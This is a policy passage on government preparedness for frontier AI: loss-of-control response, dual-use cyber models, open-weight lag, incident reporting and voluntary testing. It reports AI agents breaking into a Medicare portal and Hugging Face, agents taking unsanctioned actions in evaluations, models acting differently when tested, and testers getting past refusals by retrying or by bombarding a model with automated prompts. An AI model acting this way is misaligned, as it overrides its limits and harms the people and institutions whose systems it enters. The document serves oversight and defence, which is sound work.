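Thresholds matter most for loss of control, because delay can make containment impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The report divides the work into detection, escalation and containment, and identifies problems in each.

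Detecting loss of control depends mainly on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with few outside checks. A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. They also recommend tracking computing resources and protecting employees who report problems. Those employees may be the government's best early warning if a company hesitates to notify it.

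For escalation, they recommend that developers write clear protocols and practise them regularly, and that governments consider making companies report risks and incidents.

Containment is the weakest part. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough. Containment may also fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Somani and colleagues want developers to prepare rapid, flexible measures and support more research into what works.

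Governments can't wait for that research before writing a national loss-of-control plan. For each measure, the plan should state who can carry it out, how long it takes and when officials will stop relying on it. For example, if a cloud provider hasn't stopped the model within an hour, the plan might require the government to disconnect hospitals and power companies from the affected networks while engineers keep trying to contain the model. Officials would then know in advance when to prioritize protecting the public over stopping the model.

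Countries also need to fit this plan into their general emergency arrangements. The UK Government uses one crisis framework for all risks and adds a plan for each catastrophic risk, which divides the work between the Cabinet Office and the lead department. A loss-of-control plan could take the same form, so officials would not have to learn a separate system for AI.

### Turning a finding into a commitment

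Recognising a risk doesn't ensure that anyone acts on it. Severe space weather has been on Britain's risk register since 2011, and in 2025 the government put the chance of a severe event within five years at 5 to 25 percent. But the government still hadn't decided how resilient the country should be, according to Professional Security's *Resilience to severe space weather*, which reports on an official audit.

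Spending without a stated purpose has a similar problem. Britain plans to spend 1.5 percent of GDP on resilience and security by 2027, but a committee of MPs and peers criticised the lack of clarity about what new capability this would buy, according to UK Parliament's *MPs and Lords call for more clarity on Government’s plan*. The committee's full report also found it unclear which departments were responsible for which parts of national security.

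A commitment should therefore state what officials must be able to do and specify an owner, a legal power, a budget, a date and a retest. The table does this for the invented exercise on a runaway model, in which the provider needed an order to shut down a data centre at 3 a.m. The table's figures are also invented.

| Part | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Finding | The draft strategy let the interior ministry suspend a cloud customer but not close a data centre, so nobody could sign a lawful order. |
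| Target | At any hour, an authorised official can sign or refuse a shutdown order within 30 minutes of the request. |
| Owner | The interior ministry's director of emergencies |
| Power | A new law lets the duty official close a data centre for up to 24 hours, and a judge reviews the order within that time. |
| Budget | €540,000 a year for six duty officials; €2.1 million once to keep copies of 14 hospitals' records at a separate site |
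| Dates | Duty rota in 3 months, bill before parliament in 6, hospital copies in 12 |
| Retest | An unannounced night exercise within a month of the law taking effect, with officials who didn't play the first time |

The desk needs six officials because covering all 168 hours in a week takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. At €90,000 each, six officials cost €540,000 a year. The hospital copies cost €150,000 per hospital. A finance ministry can challenge these figures, unlike a promise to "strengthen out-of-hours response".

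Because the director can get the bill written but can't make parliament pass it, the strategy should include a fallback, such as a contract in which the provider agrees to act on a request from the ministry. The strategy should also give the director authority over the money for the hospital copies, because the health ministry might otherwise control that money.

Refusing the order counts as a pass in the retest if the right official refuses it lawfully and on time. The hospitals need a separate drill to check that they can restore their records from the copies within two days, which is how long they can manage on paper.

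Britain may make such tests more common. In November 2026 a House of Lords committee proposed making regular stress tests a legal requirement for public and private organisations, as Raj (2026) reports in *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*. A drafting team can run an exercise without such a law and use the initial findings before the exercise report is finished. The Cabinet Office says initial findings from PEGASUS, Britain's largest pandemic exercise, informed a strategy published in March 2026, months before the exercise report was due.

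Publishing early doesn't guarantee that anyone does the work, as the unfinished work on Cygnus's lessons showed, so the commitment also needs a consequence for failure. If officials miss the 30-minute target in the retest, the director could have to explain why to the cabinet within two weeks, set a new date and specify any extra money needed. Until officials pass, the strategy should state that the country can't yet order a shutdown at night, so that nobody plans as if it could.

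## Planning for models that serve both defence and attack

Stating in a strategy that the country can't order a shutdown at night helps officials plan, but it would also help an attacker decide when to strike. Some AI models create the same problem on a larger scale. If a government tightly restricts a model that is good at finding software flaws, its own defenders can't use it, but if it lets everyone use the model, it helps attackers.

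### What counts as dual use

Criminals can misuse almost any model. A translation model, for instance, can make a scam email more convincing, but its developer can block obvious scams without making the model worse at translating contracts.

Dual use in the strict sense means that the harmful use and the protective use depend on the same capability, so blocking one blocks the other. A drafting team can test for it by asking what defenders would lose if the developer blocked the task for everyone.

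Finding software flaws meets this test, because attackers and defenders search the same code for the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates this skill from building an exploit, a working way to take advantage of a flaw. Exploits are mainly useful to attackers, but defenders also need them to prove that a suspected flaw is real. Even a repair can help an attacker by showing where the flaw was. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

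Some biological design tools can help both defenders and attackers. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape existing antibodies would help vaccine makers prepare, but it would also help someone trying to defeat the vaccine. The same is true of laboratory advice. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing protocols and solving laboratory problems, which is useful for making both medicines and weapons. By contrast, a developer can block requests for a recipe for making anthrax at home with little loss to anyone, because hospitals don't need one. AISI's testers extracted such a recipe from a chatbot by bombarding it with automated prompts, The Indian Express reported.

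A software company can often ship a fix within days, while a new vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. A head start therefore helps defenders less in biology than in software, so the strategy should set rules for particular tasks rather than for whole models.

The United States once had a legal definition. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one trained on broad data, generally without human labelling, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

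- making it much easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

A model met the definition even if safeguards blocked the dangerous use. This was sensible because safeguards can fail. Despite its name, the definition covered only harmful uses. The minimum model size may also have been too high. Epoch AI cites a claim by AISLE, a security start-up, that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that a much stronger model later made famous. President Trump revoked the order, including its duty to report on such models, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

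### Claude Mythos Preview

That stronger model was Claude Mythos Preview, which the American developer Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and decided not to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partners, such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use so that they could repair their systems before other developers had similar models.

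AISI tested the model independently, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. But the network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended systems once inside the network, but that it was not yet known whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. A newer version completed all of AISI's attack simulations in May, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

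A company that calls its own product dangerous is also advertising it, so evidence from outsiders is important. Epoch AI compiled the public evidence and estimated that the preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber benchmarks, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model builds exploits. The preview's lead in finding flaws was much less clear, because Anthropic's partners were also spending far more on the search. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software in the world, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The clearest advance was therefore in building exploits, which is the skill attackers need most.

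### Which governments got access

The US government had the closest access. Grimm writes in *Getting frontier access* that the National Security Agency uses Mythos for cyberattacks and that the government also uses it to find and fix flaws in its own systems. Outside the United States, AISI was the only government body to receive the model for safety testing in April. Politico asked eight European cyber agencies, and only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic. The German agency had learned how the model worked but couldn't test it, The Decoder reported.

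At the end of May, Anthropic offered access to its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would have been the first EU body to use it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explains that the two sides still had to agree on how to keep the model secure once ENISA had access. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* adds that they were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems.

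They hadn't finished when the US government intervened. On 12 June it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a publicly released version with more safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept access to the April preview.

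The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that the government dropped most of the restrictions after about three weeks, once Anthropic had added safeguards and promised US officials more early access. More than 100 American institutions were reportedly the first to get Mythos 5 back, in late June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*.

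Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that ENISA had to wait until September for Mythos 5 and didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1. A person familiar with the matter said AISI didn't get 5.1 either, so an early start and a well-funded testing body don't guarantee access to the next version. By the end of November, verified security teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

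Governments without access to Mythos still had options. OpenAI offered the EU a cyber version of GPT-5.5 and security briefings, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. Agencies could also scan their code with public models and follow AISI's advice to install updates promptly, control who can log in and keep thorough records of activity. When Anthropic's partners repaired a widely used operating system, everyone who installed the update benefited. Those repairs don't protect software built in-house, such as a tax agency's, which no foreign company is likely to scan, so a government without access should search that software first.

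### What changes in each tool

A list of unpatched flaws can serve as a meeting agenda, but attackers could also use it to choose targets, so the drafting team needs two groups. A group with security clearance sees the flaws, the detailed test results and the terms on which the country can use a model. A group without clearance, including hospital managers, small software companies and civil society, decides what to protect first and how much disruption is acceptable, which doesn't require knowing how an attack works.

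The cleared group, where large technology companies will be well represented, could end up making all the decisions, and hospitals could never hear what they need to do. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. One safeguard is to require the cleared group to turn each finding into an instruction it can share, such as "install this update by Friday". A few people should also sit in both groups.

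A readiness assessment should cover the people who defend hospitals, ministries and power companies, as well as regulators. Assessors should check whether these defenders can use a strong model and repair flaws as fast as it finds them. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes checking, disclosing and patching them as the new bottleneck. Before counting model licences, assessors should therefore count the engineers who can test and install repairs.

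Another indicator, suggested by ENISA's long wait, is whether the country has terms for secure access ready before a developer makes an offer. In light of the June order, assessors could also ask each team which tasks would stop if its model disappeared overnight, whether it has a second model, and how many of its staff a ban on foreign nationals would exclude.

In exercises, players need to know the effects of an attack but not the method. If they are told that records at 14 hospitals are down and the supplier needs four days to restore them, they face the same decisions as they would with a detailed account of the break-in. Designers can invent the software and the flaw, and in a biological scenario they can leave out genetic changes and laboratory steps. An expert who didn't write the scenario should check it for any step that a reader couldn't easily find elsewhere.

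The notes and the after-action report need the same check, because players sometimes work out aloud how an attack could succeed. For example, an engineer who explains why an attack would fail may also reveal how to make it work.

The events of June would make a good inject. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. In the exercise, the cyber agency could lose access to its model at the same hour, halfway through checking the hospitals' software, and players would have to decide which work to continue by hand.

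### Should a government publish its weaknesses?

Every honest readiness assessment produces a list of weaknesses. The case for keeping the list secret is that publishing it would save an attacker a long search, show which weakness matters most and confirm that it is real. AI strengthens this case. The Firefox result suggests that AI can turn small technical clues into a working attack for about the price of a laptop.

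Advocates of publication reply that a capable adversary could infer the weaknesses anyway. A foreign intelligence service can read job advertisements and procurement records, scan systems from outside and use AI to do both faster. On this view, secrecy mainly keeps the information from members of parliament, citizens and hospital managers, who could press for repairs. Britain's care homes, for example, couldn't obtain the findings of Exercise Cygnus. Engineers also have a principle, from the 19th-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

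The inference argument is strongest for weaknesses that are easy to see and slow to fix. If no law permits a shutdown, anyone can discover that by reading the statutes, and publicity may help to get one passed. The argument is much weaker for a specific flaw in a hospital network, because an attacker must spend time and money to find it and can't be sure what it will lead to. An intelligence service may make the effort, but a criminal gang may choose an easier target. Kerckhoffs's principle is good advice for designing a system, but it doesn't mean that a hospital should publicise the flaws in a badly designed one.

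The lack of a night-time shutdown involves both kinds of weakness. The government can publish the gap in the law, with the date of the bill that will close it. It should list the unfilled places on the duty rota in a classified annex, and tell every team that would otherwise rely on those places being filled.

Technical details of a flaw should stay secret until a repair has reached users, not merely until someone has written it. But secrecy also needs an end date, because officials may otherwise use it to hide embarrassing failures. For flaws still awaiting a repair, governments could do as Anthropic did and publish a cryptographic hash, a string of characters computed from the details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once they are public, anyone can use it to check that nobody has altered them.

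A government could publish a hash of its classified findings and release the findings themselves after the repairs, so that parliament could see what ministers had known. Officials should add random characters to the text before hashing it, or an attacker could test guesses against the hash.

### Open-weight models and the time left to prepare

A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that the developer also permanently loses the ability to watch for misuse, ban users and improve the safeguards. Users can often remove the safeguards built into the model too. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got round this by retrying a few times. A long run of a simulated attack cost about $1.19 with V4-Pro and $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus models,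 although V4-Pro didn't get as far. Officials in the FlowGPT exercise similarly lost their leverage when an open-weight rival appeared.

Open weights also help defenders. An agency can run the model on its own computers without sending sensitive code to a foreign company, and nobody abroad can switch it off. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

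The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare. The table shows estimates of this lag from AISI and Epoch AI.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | A combined index of cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |

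The two cyber estimates use different methods and models, so they don't show that the gap is growing. The gap could also be smaller or larger than they suggest. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have underrated them slightly. But *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn six months into nearly a year. The analysis also notes that poor hosting by outside companies may make open models look worse on private tests than they are.

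Past lags also don't predict when an open-weight model will match a sudden jump. A lag of six to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview in October or November 2026, but AISI warns that its estimate doesn't show whether open models will repeat that jump. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model stronger than GLM-5.2. They found that it was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks and that it helped with attacks without refusing.

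Planners should still use the shortest estimate. If they plan on having four months and get twelve, they have spent some money early, whereas the opposite mistake leaves hospitals exposed. A government usually needs 8 to 10 months to write a strategy, so it should start patching before the strategy is finished.

### Early access or wider restriction?

Everyone in this dispute wants to keep Mythos from criminals, but they disagree about how many defenders should get such a model early and who should choose them.

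The best argument for giving defenders early access is that once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can exploit it in the updated software, including those who will use an open-weight model next year. Defenders also have advantages that most attackers lack, such as permission to test their systems and the ability to change the code. But their head start is short. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It also thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, while its programme had reached about 200 organisations.

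Seventy-six executives, investors and security researchers objected to the American order because it took strong tools away from defenders, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *U.S. Clears Anthropic Mythos 5 for Limited Release*. Grimm makes a similar case for European governments, arguing that even a small disadvantage in cyber conflict eventually decides the outcome if it lasts.

Supporters of restriction can answer that every new user is another way for the model to leak. US officials were reportedly worried that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos 5. Safeguards are only a partial answer, because Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that probably no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to attempts to get round them. Repairs are also slow. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly,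 is quoted in The Next Web as saying that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, can't change its tactics in a week. Restriction gives everyone time to catch up, which is why the software developer Willison supported it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

Much of this argument depends on how fast defenders can patch. Suppose a health ministry's model finds 1,000 serious flaws and its engineers can repair 50 a month. In six months they would repair 300. Twice as many engineers would repair 600, but a better model would only lengthen the list. A software company that can repair 500 a month would finish in two months, so early access is well worth the risk there.

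Access to a model that serves both defence and attack should go first to organisations that maintain widely used software and can repair it quickly, then expand to others as they hire engineers. Smaller public bodies may not need access, because a central government team could scan their software and send them the repairs. This would avoid adding hundreds of users.

Nationality is a poor criterion for access, since the June order excluded Anthropic's own engineers as well as any foreign spies. The number of people at risk is a better criterion, but it disadvantages small countries. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people, and few national health services serve that many. A small country has a better chance if it applies with its neighbours or through a body like ENISA. Until it gains access, it can search its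 own software for vulnerabilities with an open-weight model. It can then keep that model running in case it loses access to the stronger one.

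## Planning around private frontier developers

A backup model keeps a country's defenders working if they lose access to a stronger one, but it doesn't help the government see what is happening inside the companies that build frontier models. Those companies hold most of the information about what their models can do and have already done. They are the only ones with a practical way to stop a closed model everywhere at once, and they employ many of the people who understand it. For most governments, those people work in another country.

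A frontier developer's records alone would be more than a ministry could handle. After its agents broke into outside systems, OpenAI began searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the search uses around 7,000 dedicated chips and costs more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, the £40 million that Britain put into its incident unit would last three or four months, and the unit would still need OpenAI to hand over the data. The law seldom forces companies to share what they know. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, points out that developers don't have to disclose most of what outsiders would need to judge how far AI has automated AI research.

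### Hosting a developer, funding one, or having neither

A state that hosts frontier developers, as the United States and China do, can legislate for them, search their offices and impose export controls, as the US government did with Anthropic in June. But it may not know when to use these powers, because the warning signs appear inside the company first. It may also hesitate to use them, since these companies provide tax revenue and an advantage over rival countries.

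A state that has funded a company will find it awkward to act against it, as officials did in the FlowGPT exercise, because doing so means admitting a failure. But the state can write conditions into the funding agreement while the company still wants the money, such as prompt notice of incidents and an engineer on call. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are obvious candidates. Schwab and colleagues place both below the frontier, based on estimates of their training compute. A government that backs such a company gains experts to consult, but learns little about the stronger foreign models that criminals may use to attack its hospitals.

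Most states have neither. Schwab and colleagues say these states must govern models built by companies they can't license or tax. The states do control their own markets, public contracts and computer systems. Australia is in this position, and in 2026 it learned how quickly information reaches a government that depends on a foreign developer.

### Who knew about the Medicare breach, and when

In June an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

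The Australian government later presented almost 100 pages of emails and text messages to parliament. The table follows the timeline that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) compiled from them, and adds the parliamentary hearing. Dates are in Australian time, so the breach falls on 19 June instead of 18 June.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
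| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at 2.42 a.m. | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |
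| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach after 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover it and at least another 29 to report it, and the government took nine more to inform the Prime Minister's office. A rule requiring notice within 72 hours of discovery would have saved about 26 days, which is worthwhile, but it would not have shortened the longest delay, the time to discovery.

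OpenAI found the breach partly by luck. It was reviewing its past runs because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Without that more conspicuous incident, the review might have come much later. At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that Australia might never have found the breach if the company hadn't sent its email.

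Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Services Australia, a government agency, also spent several days checking before it alerted the rest of the government. Kwon now thinks it is better to send partial information early. A strategy can make that easier by splitting the report into a short notice within hours and a full account later.

The first notice may also be wrong. OpenAI said in its email that it had found no evidence of access to credentials. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, a later Vietnamese account, lists authentication data among what the model retrieved. Either the findings changed or the later account is mistaken. Either way, a government needs its own investigators. In Australia, the signals intelligence agency carried out a forensic investigation.

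The nine days inside the government should be the easiest to shorten. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff read the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and began checking the vulnerability on Monday. Something very similar happened in the invented country, where nobody read the incident form until after the weekend.

### What voluntary testing obtains

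The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements with major developers to test their models before release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the tests concentrate on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI can draw on expertise from a joint testing group that had members from more than ten government agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Like its British counterpart, CAISI relies on developers' willingness to take part.

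President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary process. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets out how it works:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model crosses it and becomes a "covered frontier model".
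3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose which partners get early access.

The order expressly rules out using this process to create a compulsory licence. It also set up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

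The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model could be dangerous in biology and still fall outside the process. Developers may ask about models they are still building, but the 30 days of access run up to a planned release. A model used only internally, like the agent that broke into the Medicare portal, has no release date from which to count back.

Officials finished the framework by early August but have kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies had to publish results or say who had taken part. OpenAI disclosed that it had submitted its Astra model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on joining the voluntary process: "But we of course did it."

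Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass. That reason doesn't apply to the list of participants or to what happens when a model does badly. Without those two facts, an allied government can't tell whether a newly released model went through the process, so it can't rely on the process in its own plan.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

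On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of oversight: technical controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. One control is meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways, which is what happened in Australia.

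The companies choose their own auditors. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and the auditors report to the board committee. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but those auditors work to standards someone else wrote. Under the accord, the signatories meet to develop the standards themselves. Basu (2026) sums up this part of the deal as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

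SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to deadlines for the accord when they met US officials on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before there is a minimum standard to audit against, but they could usefully spend that month finding out which records each company keeps.

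A White House task force is also building a channel through which developers can warn the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to get round safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its leaders as telling companies that "delayed notification" will "not be tolerated". But they didn't discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, on 15 October. The task force has until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Allied governments should use that time to ask Washington to commit to passing on any warning that concerns their networks.

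### Legal duties to report

A law can require a developer to report even when it would prefer to wait. American states have moved faster than Congress, with measures on reporting or audits such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The table compares some of the main reporting duties as of December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
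| EU AI Act | Duties on the most capable models have applied since August 2025 | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's emergency services office; in urgent cases, a suitable public authority |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The state government |
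| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, introduced in July 2026 | 72 hours | The federal government |
| Australian reporting duty | Under consideration | Undecided | Undecided |

These deadlines start only once the developer knows about an incident that qualifies for reporting. California's law treats a loss of control as a critical safety incident only when it causes death or injury, so the Medicare breach would probably not have qualified on that ground. Schwab and colleagues cite an earlier finding that neither the California law nor the EU's requires companies to report near misses. Even a qualifying report would have gone to Californian or EU officials, who would then have had to decide to tell the Australian government.

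Two of the federal bills come closer to the Australian case. According to Fist and colleagues, developers under the FRONTIER Act would have to state whether an incident involved internal use of a model, and would send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the risks from such use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would cover some models that a company never releases.

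State laws on AI may also not stay in force. In June the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override some of them. A strategy that relies on information from California's reports therefore needs a second source.

### Contracts and lawsuits

Governments can also use their buying power. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), a US order of July 2025 required federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. If a purchasing rule can govern how a model answers questions, another could require the supplier to report incidents within 24 hours, including those involving models the government hasn't bought. But the United States is a very large customer, and a small country would probably have to negotiate jointly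 with its neighbours to get the same clause.

Another approach is to leave the details to the companies and punish them when harm occurs. In *Why We Must Tackle AI through Laws, not Bureaucratic Regulations*, Thinkable Review argues that politicians don't need to know whether wiser models or tighter isolation would prevent the next breach, as long as the people who can prevent it are liable. Liability also gives companies a reason to spend money on safety before a breach happens.

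But a court can't punish a breach that nobody knows about. Liability alone could give developers more reason to hide incidents, so a reporting duty should carry a heavier penalty for hiding an incident than for causing one by accident. Australia is considering criminal liability for companies that fail to prevent certain violations. Báo Mới lists the problems Australia has yet to solve, including how to define negligence, how to divide responsibility between the developer and the AI system, and how to enforce a ruling across borders.

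### What companies rehearse

Frontier developers have begun to practise for a crisis too. Tom's Hardware, citing an Axios report, describes exercises in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios and said it doesn't regard them as inevitable. The planning also covers how to educate Congress after a major incident, when the planners expect lawmakers might try to slow or shut down AI development.

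That is sensible for a company to prepare, but its interests could diverge from the public's at that point. The published accounts don't include how long any company took to stop a model or whether officials took part. Even without the whole report, a government could ask each developer who can order a shutdown at night, how long the last rehearsal took, and which outside organisations the players called. If the players didn't call the national cyber agency, the developer and the government both have a gap to fix.

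A country without a testing institute could also use companies' own thresholds as triggers for action. OpenAI, for example, has classed Astra as its first model with a "critical" level of cyber capability, which brings stronger safeguards during development and before release. The government could respond to such an announcement by having hospitals install outstanding updates within a week. This trigger costs very little to set up, but it should never be the only one, because the company sets the threshold and can change it.

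### Should developers help write the strategy?

The argument for letting developers help draft the strategy is that only they know the models, so a strategy written without them will contain mistakes. Officials could easily require a company to switch off a model within ten minutes, when its engineers know that some copies run on a customer's servers and take an hour to reach. In a crisis, the government would be relying on a deadline that nobody could meet.

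A company that knows how its model works is still not a neutral judge of how the state should treat it. The June order shows how much can be at stake in the length of the government's early access. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that the rejected May draft gave the government up to 90 days of access before release to trusted partners. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the final version allows 30. According to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026), Trump had put off signing a broader version on 21 May, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders.

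Thirty days may still be the better choice. A shorter wait gets the model sooner to defenders, who need the time to repair their software, and also to paying customers. The public can't tell which reason mattered more, and officials who rely on the companies for facts may not be able to either.

Chile has a version of this problem at an earlier stage. In November its government signed a memorandum with OpenAI that creates a joint working group, meeting monthly at first, to discuss priorities, training, possible projects and their risks. El Dínamo's *En qué consiste el acuerdo del Ministerio de Ciencia y OpenAI* (2026) reports that the science ministry says the agreement involves no commercial commitments or sensitive personal data, but that it can't publish the text. In CNN Chile's *Diputada Yeomans (FA) oficia a ministra Lincolao tras acuerdo con OpenAI*, the opposition politician Gael Yeomans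 objects that a supplier would help define what the state needs before any tender exists. The ministry's assurances about data don't answer that objection. The memorandum is about using AI in government, but a supplier that helped write a safety strategy would have the same conflict of interest, with higher stakes.

A company's support for a rule is also hard to interpret, so officials have to judge the rule on its merits. Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic say that some regulation the two companies favour would burden smaller rivals more than them. But OpenAI also told the Australian inquiry that it would welcome mandatory incident reporting, which would have exposed its own delay.

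Independent evaluators, the usual answer to the conflict of interest, can check what developers say up to a point. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people in ten of its own evaluation runs. So outside testers can discover behaviour that a developer might have missed or preferred not to disclose.

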